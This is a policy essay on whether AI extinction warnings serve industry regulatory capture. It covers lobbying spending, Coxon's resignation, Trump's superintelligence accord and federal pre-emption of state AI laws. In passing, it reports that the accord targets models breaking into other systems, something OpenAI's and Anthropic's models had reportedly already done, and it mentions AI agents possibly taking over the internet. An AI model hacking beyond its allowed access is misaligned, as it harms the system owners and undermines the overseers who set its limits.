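Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the specialists would focus legislators on catastrophic risks and steer them towards licences that favoured the leading AI companies.

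Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and is short of people who understand AI, so a fellow who does can strongly influence which problems a senator hears about. Scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s without causing much alarm, but their programmes cover all of science, while Open Philanthropy took up AI mainly out of concern about catastrophe.

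It is hard to find a law that the fellows changed. Congress has passed none on catastrophic AI risk, and its best-known AI law deals with intimate images. If the fellows had any effect, it may have been on unpublished briefings and drafts. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the bills and hearing questions of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

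### What the companies lobbied for

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have set rules on catastrophic risk from AI, which Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. This fits poorly with the idea that the industry was using warnings of extinction to get itself regulated, though one or two companies may have been.

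Federal lobbying disclosures are less informative, because companies have to name the bills they lobby on but not the side they take. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, none of whose leaders signed the extinction statement, reported over $24 million, though it lobbies on much besides AI. The figures show that the companies most associated with the warnings were far from the biggest spenders.

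Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups say what they want. Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who advocate regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) puts the companies' spending on political committees that year at "hundreds of millions of dollars" but gives no breakdown. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for state AI laws.

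Supporters of AI regulation also receive industry money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. People who suspect regulatory capture will point out that this is a lot for a company to spend on getting itself regulated.

OpenAI's conduct is stranger, since its chief executive signed the extinction statement and its president helped found a committee that opposes politicians who want to act on it. The two men may disagree, or the company may want one light federal law and no state laws. That would be a kind of regulatory capture, but it would have little to do with fear of extinction.

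### Who else makes the capture charge

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation. Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements, so it could hardly hurt start-ups.

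Sacks used almost the same words as the critics of 2023 but drew the opposite conclusion. Gebru and Whittaker wanted stricter control of companies whose products were already doing harm, while Sacks wanted states to regulate AI companies less. A legislator who believes that fear of extinction is a corporate trick can cite that belief as a reason to vote for an anti-discrimination bill or against every AI bill.

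The accusation came back when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Mint's *The anonymous math geek who quit Anthropic* reports that AI boosters called his exit part of a coordinated plot to get global rules that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in the safety community for advice. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, an attack on him in the conservative Daily Wire, treats his wish for regulation as the real purpose of his warning.

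Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace where these attacks came from. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting them, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Much of the posting came from accounts tied to the White House, Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and similar groups.

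Johnston is an advocate for AI safety, and he picked the accounts because they were pushing this message, so he can't say what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry. Some of the most active accounts had no such ties that he knew of, and a few were left-wing writers who think the warnings are industry hype. He also grants that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI. But his findings are a reason to be cautious about the argument that the industry wants regulation, because people who invest in AI are paying to spread it.

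### Investment and the race with China

*Nature*'s editors claimed in 2023 that the picture of an all-powerful machine not only attracts investment but also encourages countries to race one another. They feared that such a race would produce new AI weapons and make war more likely. For present harms, the greater danger is that a government that wants to win the race stops restraining its own companies.

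Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT drove both the investment and the fear. They add that some warnings are about existing models and biological design tools that could help a person make a weapon, not about an all-powerful machine.

ChatGPT is a good explanation for the money that went into AI in 2023. On 24 May, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, forecast sales far above what investors expected, because so many companies wanted chips to build systems like ChatGPT. Nvidia first reached a market value of $1 trillion on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, but the demand for its chips came before the statement.

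The explanation is weaker for earlier years, because OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, was founded partly out of fear of AI. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought extinction risk to a wide readership, was part of the motivation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that probably nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Early safety researchers had kept quiet because they were afraid that publicity would start a race. Even if ChatGPT caused most of what critics blame on the warnings of 2023, it may itself be partly a result of the warnings of 2014. It might have come later without them, though Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design it runs on, and somebody would probably have built a popular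 chatbot.

Marcus gives no figures for his claim that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after each warning. A fair test would compare funding for companies that build frontier models with funding for, say, medical AI start-ups in the months before and after a famous warning. The people who profit from investment in AI don't behave as if the warnings help them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of Armageddon irresponsible in September 2026. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Sacks, a presidential adviser, demanded that Anthropic's planned share offering wait until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, which suggests that a warning can endanger a share sale as well as promote it.

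The rivalry between states is also older than the warnings of 2023. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. A politician can support the AI race without believing in the danger. Salon quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins with AI wins" in the same month that he called fears of an AI apocalypse a hoax.

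One piece of evidence supports *Nature*'s editors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Bostrom's book about how a superintelligence might end humanity made the term famous. Trump has kept the promise of enormous power without the danger, which is roughly what the editors feared politicians would take from the story.

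### "Sincere but simply wrong"

Arvind Narayanan had already given up the distraction argument by October 2026, when he and his regular co-author, Sayash Kapoor, criticized the warnings on other grounds on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They think people have been choosing between believing that AI is about to threaten humanity's existence and believing that the people who say so are lying. They propose a third view, that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety".

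Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety camp that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and they see pandemics as the clearest case. A 2019 report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in the field estimates the chance of a catastrophe. They call Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet somewhat hyperbolic, but they want people to study it.

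Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a warped media environment favours warnings of extinction over better-grounded concerns. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue, so well-supported warnings seldom reach the public. The break-in at Hugging Face produced "a smattering of headlines", while Coxon's prediction produced far more.

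This is close to the distraction argument, except that the neglected danger is a large cyberattack instead of discrimination. But by their own account, the break-in had failed to become big news before Coxon spoke, because hacks are reported every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. He can't have pushed the story out of the news, and he may have revived interest in it by citing it on CNN.

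Narayanan and Kapoor's pandemic example also weakens their argument. Eleven panels gave sober warnings based on good evidence, and governments ignored most of the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why people who have watched this happen want to "ratchet up the rhetoric", but they ask whether doing so leads to better policy. The pandemic shows that calm, accurate warnings often fail to produce better policy, so the example gives the safety camp little reason to return to such warnings.

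The worry about backlash is more convincing over a longer period. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2031, many people will remember that Coxon named the end of the decade and forget that he said "could". An official who has learned to ignore AI researchers may then also ignore Gebru and Buolamwini, who never made the prediction, or a researcher who has found that a hospital's software leads to worse care for black patients.

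People on the safety side disagree about how to avoid this. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* advises anyone who shares such fears to state their real views as if they were obvious and sensible, without sounding ashamed of them. One reader replied that people have learned to brush off wild claims because they hear so many, from conspiracy theories to get-rich-quick schemes. Speaking with confidence may not help if it makes a scientist sound more like the people who make those claims.

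### Trump's answer and the White House accord

Trump rejected the September warnings within days. He wrote that AI needed only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" to keep it in check. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Johnston.

Little suggests that support for regulation fell that autumn, as it should have if rejected warnings discredit regulation in general. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, called the risk "scary as hell". Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported that more politicians than ever were discussing the subject, though it predicted no law before the new year because the House had just started a seven-week recess.

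Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The poll is weak evidence of voters' views on extinction, because it lumped AI together with data centres, which many voters dislike for their effect on power bills. Over two dozen members of the House from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Americans already wanted more regulation before Coxon spoke. In an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

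Even Trump shifted his position slightly, announcing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team is supposed to check these controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a board committee to oversee the process.

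Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves".

The accord is a better example of possible capture than anything Altman said in 2023. The signatories will meet regularly to write standards for their industry, and governments may later turn those standards into law. No official chooses the auditor or the method of testing. The accord doesn't name discrimination, chatbots that encourage suicide, or fraud among its dangers, so a law based on it might leave them out too. But this administration had already dropped fairness from its instructions to government AI scientists, and the accord seems unlikely to have covered bias even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Its clause on hacking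 also deals with something that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had already done.

### Which state laws Washington wants to override

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. States have written most American AI law. In 2025 their legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and passed 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours pre-emption. Overriding state laws could therefore remove more protection from present harms than the loss of press coverage or grants has.

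| Attempt | What it would override | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | States' AI laws, for ten years | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | "Onerous" state AI laws | Child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, in any law Congress writes |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State laws that impose "undue burdens" | General laws that protect children and consumers, zoning, and states' own use of AI |
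| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Laws on how people use AI; general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents | General laws, rules for users of AI, protections for minors and state purchasing |

Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) criticises one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Trump argued that the ban might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to deny some broadband money to states with onerous ones. He asked that any federal law leave state child safety rules in place, but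 did not ask the same for civil rights rules.

Trump's order contains nothing about extinction. He cited the race with America's adversaries, the difficulty of complying with 50 sets of rules, and ideological bias. The race therefore helped endanger a protection against a present harm, but it had begun without the extinction warnings.

The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The replacement relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Critics can point out that Musk warned about losing control of civilisation when he signed the pause letter in 2023, and that his company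 then fought a law against discrimination. But xAI would have had the same reason to sue if he had never mentioned extinction.

The White House has opposed rules on catastrophic risks as well. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, child protection plans too. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. The child protection measure failed along with the one against distant dangers because they were in the same bill and had the same opponent.

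The Great American AI Act comes closest of any proposal to what the capture theorists feared. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. In return, the act would bar states for three years from regulating how anyone builds AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

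Trahan's office named two Californian laws that the draft would affect, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which an illustrator could use to find out whether a company took her work. The draft would also end parts of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated content to help people recognise deepfakes. Here legislators offered to give up protections against present harms in the same bill that would regulate catastrophic ones.

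Two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade union federation AFL-CIO attacked the pre-emption. That looks like capture, but not all safety advocates sided with the companies. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Catastrophic risk gave the companies something to bargain with, but the industry had wanted pre-emption for years before anyone proposed trading it for audits. Butler traces the companies' complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws to California's privacy law of 2020, and the moratorium of 2025 offered no protection from catastrophe in exchange.

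Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers frontier models, would pre-empt much less than the draft. Rules on training data don't obviously fall under any of the three subjects it would bar states from regulating, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of risk disclosure and incident reporting. The bill would therefore mostly threaten laws that the safety camp fought for.

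States could still lose some of their power to regulate present harms if judges interpret the word "developer" broadly. The bill lets states regulate businesses that use AI, but a bank that retrains a model to assess loans might claim that it is a developer and that a state can't require a bias audit. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned Congress that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

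On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed making the clause a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this the latest in a run of setbacks for the industry. The September warnings may have helped, since Trahan also wants to add rules on AI systems that help build their successors. But a Democratic majority is enough to explain why she no longer needs to concede as much. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

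On 1 December Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, debated pre-emption in Washington. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia suggested the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep their power over matters such as children's safety online, deepfakes and fraud. He did not mention discrimination as an example. Under this arrangement, a federal law on catastrophic risks would not override a state law on deepfakes.
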